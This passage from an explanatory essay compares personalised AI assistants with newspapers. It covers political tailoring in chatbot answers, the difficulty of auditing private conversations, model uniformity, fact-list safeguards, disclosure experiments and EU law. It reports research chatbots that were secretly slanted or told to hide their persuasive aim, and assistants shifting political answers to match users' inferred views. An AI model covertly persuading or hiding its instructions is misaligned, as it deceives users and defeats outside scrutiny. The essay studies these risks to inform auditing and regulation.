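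Those figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the description was in the model's instructions, where it may have looked like a request to tailor the answer. In a small check, the AI judges' scores also matched human ratings only moderately well.

Chatbots can have more information about people than newspapers do, and they use it. This may not make them much more persuasive, since personal data added only about half a point to persuasion in the largest experiments. It may have a larger effect on what people are told.

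### How far do answers depend on who asks?

In September 2024, *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* reported that most models were generic and gave neutral or diplomatic replies meant to appeal broadly. Later work found more variation. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT's responses matched the political views it had inferred for each invented user. Even when two users got the same topics, the reasoning and vocabulary differed. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) summarises research in which answers changed with a user's race, gender and age, and user attributes affected even tasks with a correct answer.

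Timoneda's experiment is the most useful here because it separates contested questions from settled ones. It consisted of 7,500 conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. Within each topic, the scripted users differed only in their randomly assigned views. They revealed those views in small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

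On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position in 93 per cent of its answers, and those positions averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 never took a position in 900 answers. Claude took one in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3 per cent of those to everyone else. DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral refused at least three quarters of the time, but the positions they did take varied with the user's politics.

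The differences nearly disappeared on settled questions. For four of the six systems, answers to climate sceptics and to people who accepted the evidence differed by less than 0.2 points. Grok was the main exception: its answers scored 6.8 for strong sceptics and 8.4 for those who strongly accepted the evidence. Every system condemned Nazism, even to users who sympathised with it.

All six systems readily adapted to the user's taste on a trivial question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that developers chose to make them restrained on politics. "Chose" may be too strong, since training can produce habits that nobody specified.

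These conversations were more political than most, since the users stated their views on one issue at length and people seldom discuss politics with an assistant. Timoneda also reached the commercial models through interfaces for programmers, and the companies' own apps may add other instructions. Still, the pattern differs from a newspaper's. As Timoneda points out, a newspaper's editorial policy is a special case in which it makes no difference who the reader is.

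### Who can check what was said?

Suppose a newspaper has 20 stories and shows each reader five of them. The number of possible selections is

20! / (5! × 15!) = 15,504

which sounds unmanageable. But anyone who wants to check what the paper published still has only 20 texts to read. At ten minutes each, that takes less than three and a half hours. If a campaign instead generates a different message for each of a million people, there are a million texts. Checking them at the same speed would take one person about 83 years of full-time work.

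| Arrangement | What a million people get | Texts to check | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edition for all | The same 20 stories | 20 | A copy of the paper |
| Personalised selection | Five of the 20 stories each | 20 | The stories, and a record of who saw which |
| Per-reader rewriting | Five stories each, in the reader's own version | 5 million | Every version, and the source reports |
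| Tailored persuasion | One message each | 1 million | The messages, which only the sender and the recipients have |

Chopra and colleagues used software to compare the facts in more than 59,000 versions of news stories. They could do this because they had every version and a source report to check it against. Software could process a million persuasive messages too, but outsiders have no access to people's conversations with an assistant, and a persuasive message often has no original. Personalised selection has a milder form of this problem, since reading all 20 stories does not show whether the paper withheld the pool story from half the town.

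According to Timoneda, users can't do this checking themselves because they see only their own conversations. Someone whom an assistant refuses to answer can't know that it answered somebody else. Averages can also hide such differences. If researchers count refusals as neutral, a system that tells liberals one thing and conservatives the opposite may get the same average score as one that refuses everyone.

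Historians will have even more difficulty, because companies withdraw old models, whereas libraries keep old newspapers. Timoneda tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. In the few cases where Grok 3 took a position on abortion with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3's averages with these users were between 3.9 and 4.7. When refusals were counted as neutral, the overall averages were 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so the change hardly showed. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on it, and Timoneda could compare the two versions only because the earlier transcripts had survived.

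Some AI answers are public. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of social media exchanges, includes people asking Grok which of three Nigerian politicians it would choose, and anyone can read the reply. Persuasion before AI was often private, too. A canvasser could tell each household something different and leave no record. A chatbot's operator can keep full logs, so AI persuasion could in principle be easier to check than canvassing, if somebody independent gets to see them.

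### Political adverts that only their targets see

Targeted political adverts on social media fall between a newspaper and a chatbot. A campaign could pay Facebook to show an advert to a chosen group without posting it on the campaign's own page. Rivals and journalists outside the group might never learn of the advert, and so could not respond to it. Kirk and colleagues consider targeted advertising particularly damaging when people are unaware of its influence.

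But a campaign normally showed each advert to many people, which made copies easier to collect. Suppose a campaign has 500 adverts and shows each to a different group of 2,000 people, a million in all. A watchdog recruits 5,000 of the million at random, and they pass on every advert they see. On average, ten of them will see any given advert. The chance that none of them sees it is about 1 in 20,000, so the watchdog will almost certainly collect all 500.

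If the campaign writes a million different messages, the same volunteers supply 5,000 of them, or 0.5 per cent. That is enough to estimate how often the messages make false claims. If one in a hundred does, the sample should contain about 50 false messages. The sample is much worse for finding rare claims, since a particular lie told to only 100 people has a roughly 40 per cent chance of appearing in it.

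Facebook opened a public archive of political adverts in 2018. An archive suits adverts because the advertiser submits each one as a finished text before anyone sees it. A chatbot writes its replies in response to what the user writes, so nobody can file them in advance.

### Responsibility and cost

A newspaper carries its publisher's name, so readers know where to send complaints. An AI assistant's answer takes more steps to produce. A developer trains the model on text that other people wrote, human raters rank its answers, and then a company adds instructions and filters. Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of this, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced an answer. Grok's change between releases, for example, fits its owner's public statements, but it could also be a side effect of other training decisions.

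The contrast with newspapers rests mainly on argument, and in some cases it is weaker than it looks. Newspapers print agency reports they did not write, and may rely on outside suppliers for their recommendation software. A campaign that sends AI messages under its own name is clearly responsible for them. Responsibility is harder to assign for assistants with several companies behind them, and for open models such as Gemma and DeepSeek, which other people can alter and run without the developer's control.

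Cost distinguishes AI from print more than from the web, since a website could already give each reader a different page for almost nothing. AI lowers the cost of writing the text and holding the conversation. *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, argues that chatbots combine audience analysis, writing and distribution, which communications firms and marketing professionals used to divide between them. A person would need more than seven years of full-time work to have a nine-minute conversation with each of 100,000 people, while a chatbot can have many of those conversations at once.

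Finding out what happened is still expensive, because a newspaper has to send someone to the council meeting. A persuader can take the facts from the newspaper or do without them, so AI has lowered the persuader's costs more than the reporter's. But producing arguments cheaply does not bring them an audience, as the eight weeks of hidden arguments on Velez's platform showed.

### "Hypercustomization"

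In *The Governance & Behavioral Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Hypercustomization Capabilities*, Abels, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2025) combine several of these differences in the concept of "hypercustomization", which means that an AI application adjusts its responses during use to a person's explicit and implicit preferences. They start from the comparison with social media feeds, but treat hypercustomization as a new level of customisation. They warn that it can reinforce false beliefs and so add to misinformation and polarisation.

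They also name four obstacles to controlling it: the applications lack transparency, their interactions with users are hard to observe, people rely on them too much, and warning messages do not work well. No study described so far found that warnings failed to protect people's trust in newspapers' facts, so the last obstacle is a separate claim about AI. It matters because warning labels are the cheapest remedy.

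Kirk and colleagues give a fuller account, with benefits as well as risks. They write the difference as a formula. An ordinary language model picks each word w at position t according to its probability given the words so far, p(wₜ | w₍<t₎). A personalised model also conditions on the user Uᵢ:

p(wₜ | w₍<t₎, Uᵢ)

In practice the two often come to the same thing, since a profile of the user can simply be part of the prompt.

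Kirk and colleagues list benefits and risks for individuals and for society, many of which come in pairs. A model with access to someone's medical history can give more useful advice, but has to hold sensitive data. A model that seems to understand its user is better company, but people may confide too much in it. Personalisation can also correct a fault in giving everyone the same answer. When asked what a wedding looks like, for example, one early system favoured Western customs. Chander makes a similar complaint about newspapers for the majority. But Kirk and colleagues also fear that personalised models will divide people into echo chambers and help persuaders exploit what they know about users.

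One proposal for limiting personalisation has three levels. The law forbids some content whatever the user wants, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company decides what else its models will not do, so one may allow partisan answers and another may not. Users can personalise whatever remains, such as reading level and style.

Kirk and colleagues' 2024 account of what could go wrong offers little independent support for the comparison with newspapers, because it is based partly on research on social media, recommendation systems and personalised news. When they warn about polarisation, they therefore assume that the new technology will behave like the old ones. If the evidence about filter bubbles in news is weak, that warning is weaker too.

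### A few models for millions of people

AI might leave people with more in common than newspapers did, although the differences so far concern whether it leaves them with less. A town's residents may read several newspapers and follow hundreds of accounts on social media, but put their questions to the same three or four assistants. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes technologies that make people's views of the world diverge, such as social media, from those that make them converge. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the writer Dan Williams, who calls language models "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts.

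Some evidence supports this. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how the main chatbots shape political conversations, and found that all of them nudge people away from the extremes. Timoneda's results on climate change also support it, since most of the systems gave sceptics and non-sceptics the same account of the science, while rival newspapers often gave their readers different ones.

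*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) takes 195 debates in which the New York Times had invited several people to answer one question, and compares their essays with essays that five leading models wrote on the same questions. It counts a main argument as unique if no other essay from the same group (people or models) made substantially the same one. Among people, 65.3 per cent of main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent among the models when one typical argument was taken from each.

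In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up a marketing-driven quest for sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued something similar. The others wrote about topics such as handwashing, religious purification and what hygiene means in different cultures.

The comparison probably exaggerates the loss. The newspaper's editors presumably invited people who would disagree, and few readers met nine views of cleanliness in an ordinary week. Taking one typical argument from each model also removes some of the variety. When Kim and colleagues asked models for essays that differed as much as possible, 45 to 82 per cent of a model's arguments were unique, though each model still missed about half of the arguments people made.

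Researchers disagree about how uniform the models are. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind", in which different models give much the same answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found the evidence weaker than that name suggests. Jiang and colleagues had counted two answers as alike if they scored above a similarity threshold, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers with different ideas also passed it, because both answers responded to the same request. Comparable pairs in the original data passed two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains. When 15 models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river.

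Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that nobody had compared the models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made that comparison for 23 models in 13 languages and found that the models' answers were more alike than people's in every language. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. People who use different assistants therefore get somewhat more varied answers than people who share one.

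This and the finding that answers follow the user's politics can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Kim's main test gave the models no information about their readers, so it measured what they write by default. Even when Kim and colleagues told the models which position to argue, and gave them a writer's background and tone, the models' supporting reasons remained less varied than people's. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) suggests that the two tendencies may work together, separating users by identity while drawing content towards a narrow centre. A conservative and a liberal might get opposite conclusions, each supported by the same few arguments that everyone else on their side gets.

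More uniform answers would not restore everything that newspapers provided. Two neighbours who separately ask an assistant about the pool may get the same facts and still lack common knowledge. If the answer is wrong, everyone who asked gets the same error, and there may be no rival paper to point it out. Sourati (2026) adds that groups benefit from differences in how people write and think, and that widely used models may reduce those differences.

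People may also start choosing assistants for their politics. In Timoneda's experiment, strongly liberal users got an average answer on abortion of 8.4 from GPT-5.5 and about 4 from Grok, in the rare cases where Grok took a position. That gap is wider than the gap between GPT-5.5's answers to strong liberals and strong conservatives. The choice of assistant mattered at least as much as what users told it about themselves, much as the choice of a party newspaper once mattered.

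## What could keep a common public record when every text is different?

Newspapers can preserve a common record more easily than AI assistants can, because a newspaper controls the whole page and can compare each version with the original report.

### Stories that everyone gets

The simplest safeguard is to keep part of the page the same for every reader, as the German news site did with its top three stories. Suppose each reader gets n stories, of which k are common to all and the rest are different for everyone. The overlap between any two readers is then

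k / (2n − k)

If two readers get five stories each, sharing one gives an overlap of 1/9, or about 0.11, and sharing three gives 3/7, or about 0.43. They must share two thirds of their stories for the overlap to reach one half. A single reserved slot therefore adds little overlap, although an editor can use it for the story that people most need to share. The slot should reduce traffic very little, since the German editor's choices got slightly more clicks than the software's across all visits.

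A manager at a German broadcaster suggested to Yu and colleagues that one recommended item in five should come from outside the listener's "echo chamber". This would broaden what each person hears, but it wouldn't give listeners more in common if each of them got a different item.

Common knowledge also requires readers to know which stories are shared. A heading such as "Everyone sees these stories" would identify these. No experiment described so far has tested such a heading, or measured whether readers know more of the same facts when slots are reserved for shared stories.

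Common slots also work only if the publisher controls distribution. A Chinese journalist in the same study pointed out that if a newsroom uploads ten videos about a landslide in Nepal, the platform's algorithm determines who sees which ones.

### A master version and a list of facts

When a model rewrites each story, a newspaper can publish one reviewed original and link every version to it. Two readers who disagree about the swimming pool could open the same text to settle it, and historians could preserve the original. Yu and colleagues recommend that newsrooms make each version traceable in this way.

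The link helps only if readers follow it. Hardly anyone in the TailorMadeTimes experiment used the sliders to see how a story looked from the other side, so probably few people would open the original unless they had a reason to doubt their own version. Readers who already disagree about a story could use the link to settle the argument, but it would do less to prevent one.

A list of required facts works without any effort from readers. The journalist who writes the report marks the few facts that every version must contain, software checks each version against the list, and the model tries again if one is missing. This could do much better than telling the models to preserve meaning, which raised the share of essential facts they kept by only about 5 percentage points.

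Suppose a model keeps each fact 75 per cent of the time, and the checking software is wrong 9 per cent of the time whether the fact is present or missing, roughly its rate of disagreement with human reviewers in Yu's test. The software will mark a fact as present in 0.75 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 70.5 per cent of cases, and will be right to do so in 68.25 per cent of all cases. So about 97 per cent of the facts that pass the check are present. With three required facts, about 91 per cent of approved versions would contain all three, compared with 42 per cent of unchecked ones. The model would need about three attempts per approved version.

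This estimate is optimistic because it treats attempts and errors as independent. A model that leaves out a fact for young readers may well leave it out again, and the software may keep making the same error on a difficult fact. Still, the gain is so large that even a much less reliable check would work better than an instruction.

A list protects only what someone has decided to put on it, and checking a text against it won't reveal slanted wording. Ordinary fact-checking can miss omissions that a list could catch. One of the journalists Yu and colleagues interviewed makes ten short versions of a master article and checks them for accuracy, but a version can be accurate in every sentence and still omit something essential.

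Newsrooms may also apply these safeguards unevenly. The interviewees expected automation in overnight news, weather and minority-language bulletins, but wanted to keep people in charge of flagship programmes. Audiences for the smaller services would then rely most on unreviewed text.

### Auditing assistants with invented users

Outsiders can test an assistant by posing as different invented users and asking it the same questions, as Timoneda did on abortion and climate change. They can do this without the company's cooperation or any real person's data.

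An audit should also send the same profile several times, because a model's answers vary even when the profile doesn't. Suppose two answers to the same parent share 0.7 of their facts on average, while an answer to a parent and one to a shopkeeper share 0.6. Only the 0.1 difference is due to the profiles. Without the repeats, an auditor would wrongly attribute all of the variation to the profiles.

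This kind of audit finds slants on the subjects the auditor thinks to ask about. Velez and colleagues built a secretly slanted assistant that mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, so it would have been hard to catch by accident. An auditor reading 100 everyday conversations would probably see a few mentions, but would have no reason to find them suspicious without an unslanted assistant for comparison. An auditor who asked directly about basic income might have noticed the slant at once.

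Invented users also lack the months of history that a real user's assistant may remember. An audit describes what an assistant would tell certain people, so it is not a record of what the assistant actually told anyone.

### Keeping the conversations

Researchers need records to find out what an assistant told people. Velez and colleagues had complete records because they ran the platform. The 92,308 conversations in their hidden-argument group showed how many people never saw basic income mentioned. They also showed that arguments for basic income were easier to slip in than arguments against it. Of the people assigned the favourable arguments, 65 per cent saw a mention, compared with 56 per cent of those assigned the opposing ones. A survey could not have established either fact, since few people would remember a passing remark.

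Keeping a record of people's conversations with AI assistants would compromise their privacy. People discuss their health, money and relationships with assistants, and removing names doesn't help much when the conversation itself identifies the person. A general archive of everyone's conversations would be a worse problem than the lack of a common record.

Other options are less intrusive. Companies can publish totals, as Anthropic did for the American midterms, though outsiders then have to trust the company's categories. Companies could also let approved researchers analyse the stored conversations and take away only the results. Users could also volunteer their own conversations, which protects privacy best, but the people who volunteer are not typical users.

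Another option is to publish the chatbot's instructions instead of its conversations. A campaign that sends a million different messages may have given its chatbot a single set of instructions, so the public could read one text instead of a million. Publishing the instructions would have exposed the assistant in Velez's experiment without revealing anything about users. It would not expose a slant that came from training, and it works only if someone can verify that the chatbot is using the published instructions.

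### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what happens when people can read a chatbot's instructions. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some people saw no notice, some saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim.

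| What people saw | Average shift towards the campaign's side (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| An AI label | 13.1 |
| An AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98 per cent of every group knew that they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The instructions were new to people, and those who had read them argued back more and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. A campaign therefore has good reason not to disclose its instructions voluntarily.

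In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that does not depend on the persuader's honesty. Before a conversation with a chatbot, some of their 3,208 American participants read a few sentences saying that chatbots make honest mistakes, but that people can also prompt chatbots to persuade, and the chatbots may then emphasise one side of an issue. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 then argued with participants about housing. In the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and a third group read the warning and also learned which side the chatbot would take.

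Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent. Naming the chatbot's side made no detectable difference, which suggests that a general warning is enough. Trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

The size of the effect depends on the averaging method. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed 2.06 points. The average shift without a warning was 8.42 points, so the cut looks closer to a quarter than a half. But part of that shift may not be persuasion. The chatbot usually argued against people's first answers, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. The warnings may therefore have removed a larger share of the actual persuasion.

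Both studies measured attitudes straight after the conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to disclosures and stop noticing them. Even so, the results suggest that warnings can work better than Abels and colleagues feared, as long as they are about persuasion and not just about AI.

Neither study measured which facts people took away. Persuasive chatbots rely heavily on factual claims, most of them accurate, so a warning that makes people discount the chatbot may make them discount true claims along with false ones. Orchinik and Rand say future work should test this. Warnings make voters harder to persuade, but don't show them what the chatbot told other people.

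### Replies written for one person

Tailoring could also help correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than their own open conversation had on opinion about basic income. Such conversations can respond to the specific evidence a person finds convincing.

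It is less clear that using a person's history improves a reply. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. They compared 36 ways of producing replies. Some used only the comment, while others added the preceding messages, ten earlier comments by the same person or a summary of that person's style and interests. For some, they also trained the model on earlier replies to hate speech or on conversations from Reddit.

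People then rated replies from seven of these methods. Adding the conversation and the author's history to the prompt, without further training, made replies seem more suitable and more persuasive. Several more elaborate methods made them worse. But the raters were bystanders guessing whether a reply would make the author more civil. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies adapted to hateful posts increased toxicity, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posting. The field experiment deserves more weight on this point because it recorded what the people who wrote the posts did next.

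These studies are about toxicity, not factual errors, but they show that a tailored text can be public. Everyone who opens the Reddit thread can read the same reply, even if a model wrote it for one person. A chatbot that corrects someone in a private conversation adds another text that nobody else can check. It could avoid much of this problem by linking to a public page with the same correction and its evidence.

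### What European law covers

The European Union has the most relevant legislation. This is how its main rules stood in early December 2026:

| Rule | Applies | Does it cover a private conversation with an assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act: platforms explain their recommendations, and very large services offer an option without profiling | Since 2024; ChatGPT's extra duties start by January 2027 | Partly; the position of ChatGPT's ordinary chat is unsettled |
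| Regulation 2024/900: political adverts name their sponsor and explain their targeting | Since October 2025 | No |
| AI Act, Article 5: ban on harmful manipulation | Since February 2025 | Yes, but only where significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 50(1): people are told that they are dealing with an AI | Since August 2026 | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50(4): publishers label AI text on matters of public interest | Since August 2026 | No |
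| AI Act, high-risk rules: logs and human oversight, among other duties | From December 2027 | Yes, if the system is intended to influence votes |

The Digital Services Act does little about newspapers' own recommendations, because its rules for platforms cover services that carry other people's content. An option without profiling doesn't give everyone the same feed either, because users have to choose it and the platform can still sort by location or by the accounts a person follows.

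ChatGPT is the test case for assistants. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing risks to elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026) point out that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that many conversations don't involve a web search. They argue that the risk assessment should still cover the chat function as a related system, but this remains unsettled.

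The designation also lets approved outside researchers request internal data to study such risks. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can get only what is publicly accessible, which excludes private conversations. OpenAI will also have to publish an archive of the adverts it shows in ChatGPT.

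### Political adverts

EU Regulation 2024/900 provides for a public European repository of online political adverts. Each political advert must name its sponsor, and if the sponsor used personal data to target it, the recipient must be able to find out how. Online targeting with personal data requires the person's explicit consent for that purpose, and the regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions or ethnicity.

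Google announced in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025 that they would stop carrying political adverts in the EU before the main rules took effect, citing legal uncertainty and practical difficulties. Their withdrawal removed a lot of targeted advertising, but the repository will also hold much less. Campaigns can still post ordinary messages or use chatbots, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation does not govern. They propose applying its logic to chatbots by requiring campaigns to disclose the chatbots' instructions and opening those disclosures to audit.

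### The AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers private conversations, but only when the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It would probably not cover an assistant that shifts opinion slightly with mostly accurate arguments. A 2026 amendment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, but none on political persuasion.

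Under Article 50(1), companies must tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This label made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Companies must also put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated content. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market. The mark can help identify a text as AI-generated, but it doesn't show whom the text was meant to persuade.

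Article 50(4) concerns newspapers more directly. It requires publishers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision. Under the guidelines, which are not binding, the reviewer must check the facts, and spell-checking, automated review or a quick approval is not enough. The exemption no longer applies if an AI reformulates the text after an editor has approved it.

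A newspaper that rewrites an approved report for each reader therefore can't rely on the editor's approval of the original, even if software checks every version against a list of facts. But the duty to label covers only published text, which the European Commission defines as text that a fairly large number of unrelated people can access. It doesn't cover a chatbot's news summary that only its user can see. A newspaper's version for all parents would presumably count as published, but a version for one parent might not. The duty seems less likely to apply as the text becomes more individual, which is when a common record is hardest to keep.

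The high-risk rules come closest to requiring records of AI persuasion. They require AI systems intended to influence an election or how people vote to be able to log their operation automatically. The 2026 amendment delayed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Even then, the logs will be for the companies and the authorities, and researchers will have no general right to see them. The rules also may not cover a general-purpose assistant that influences votes without being intended to.

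### American rules

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe the United States, the EU and Britain as moving towards mandatory disclosure of AI in politics, but American rules are much patchier. Federal rules require paid online political adverts to name their sponsor but don't require a public archive of them, and Google and Meta set up their American archives voluntarily. Since 2019 California has prohibited people from using a bot to influence a vote while deceiving voters about whether it is human. That can cover a private conversation, but a campaign complies by disclosing that voters are talking to a bot. Requiring campaigns to disclose a chatbot's instructions would be more useful, though it would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel political speech.
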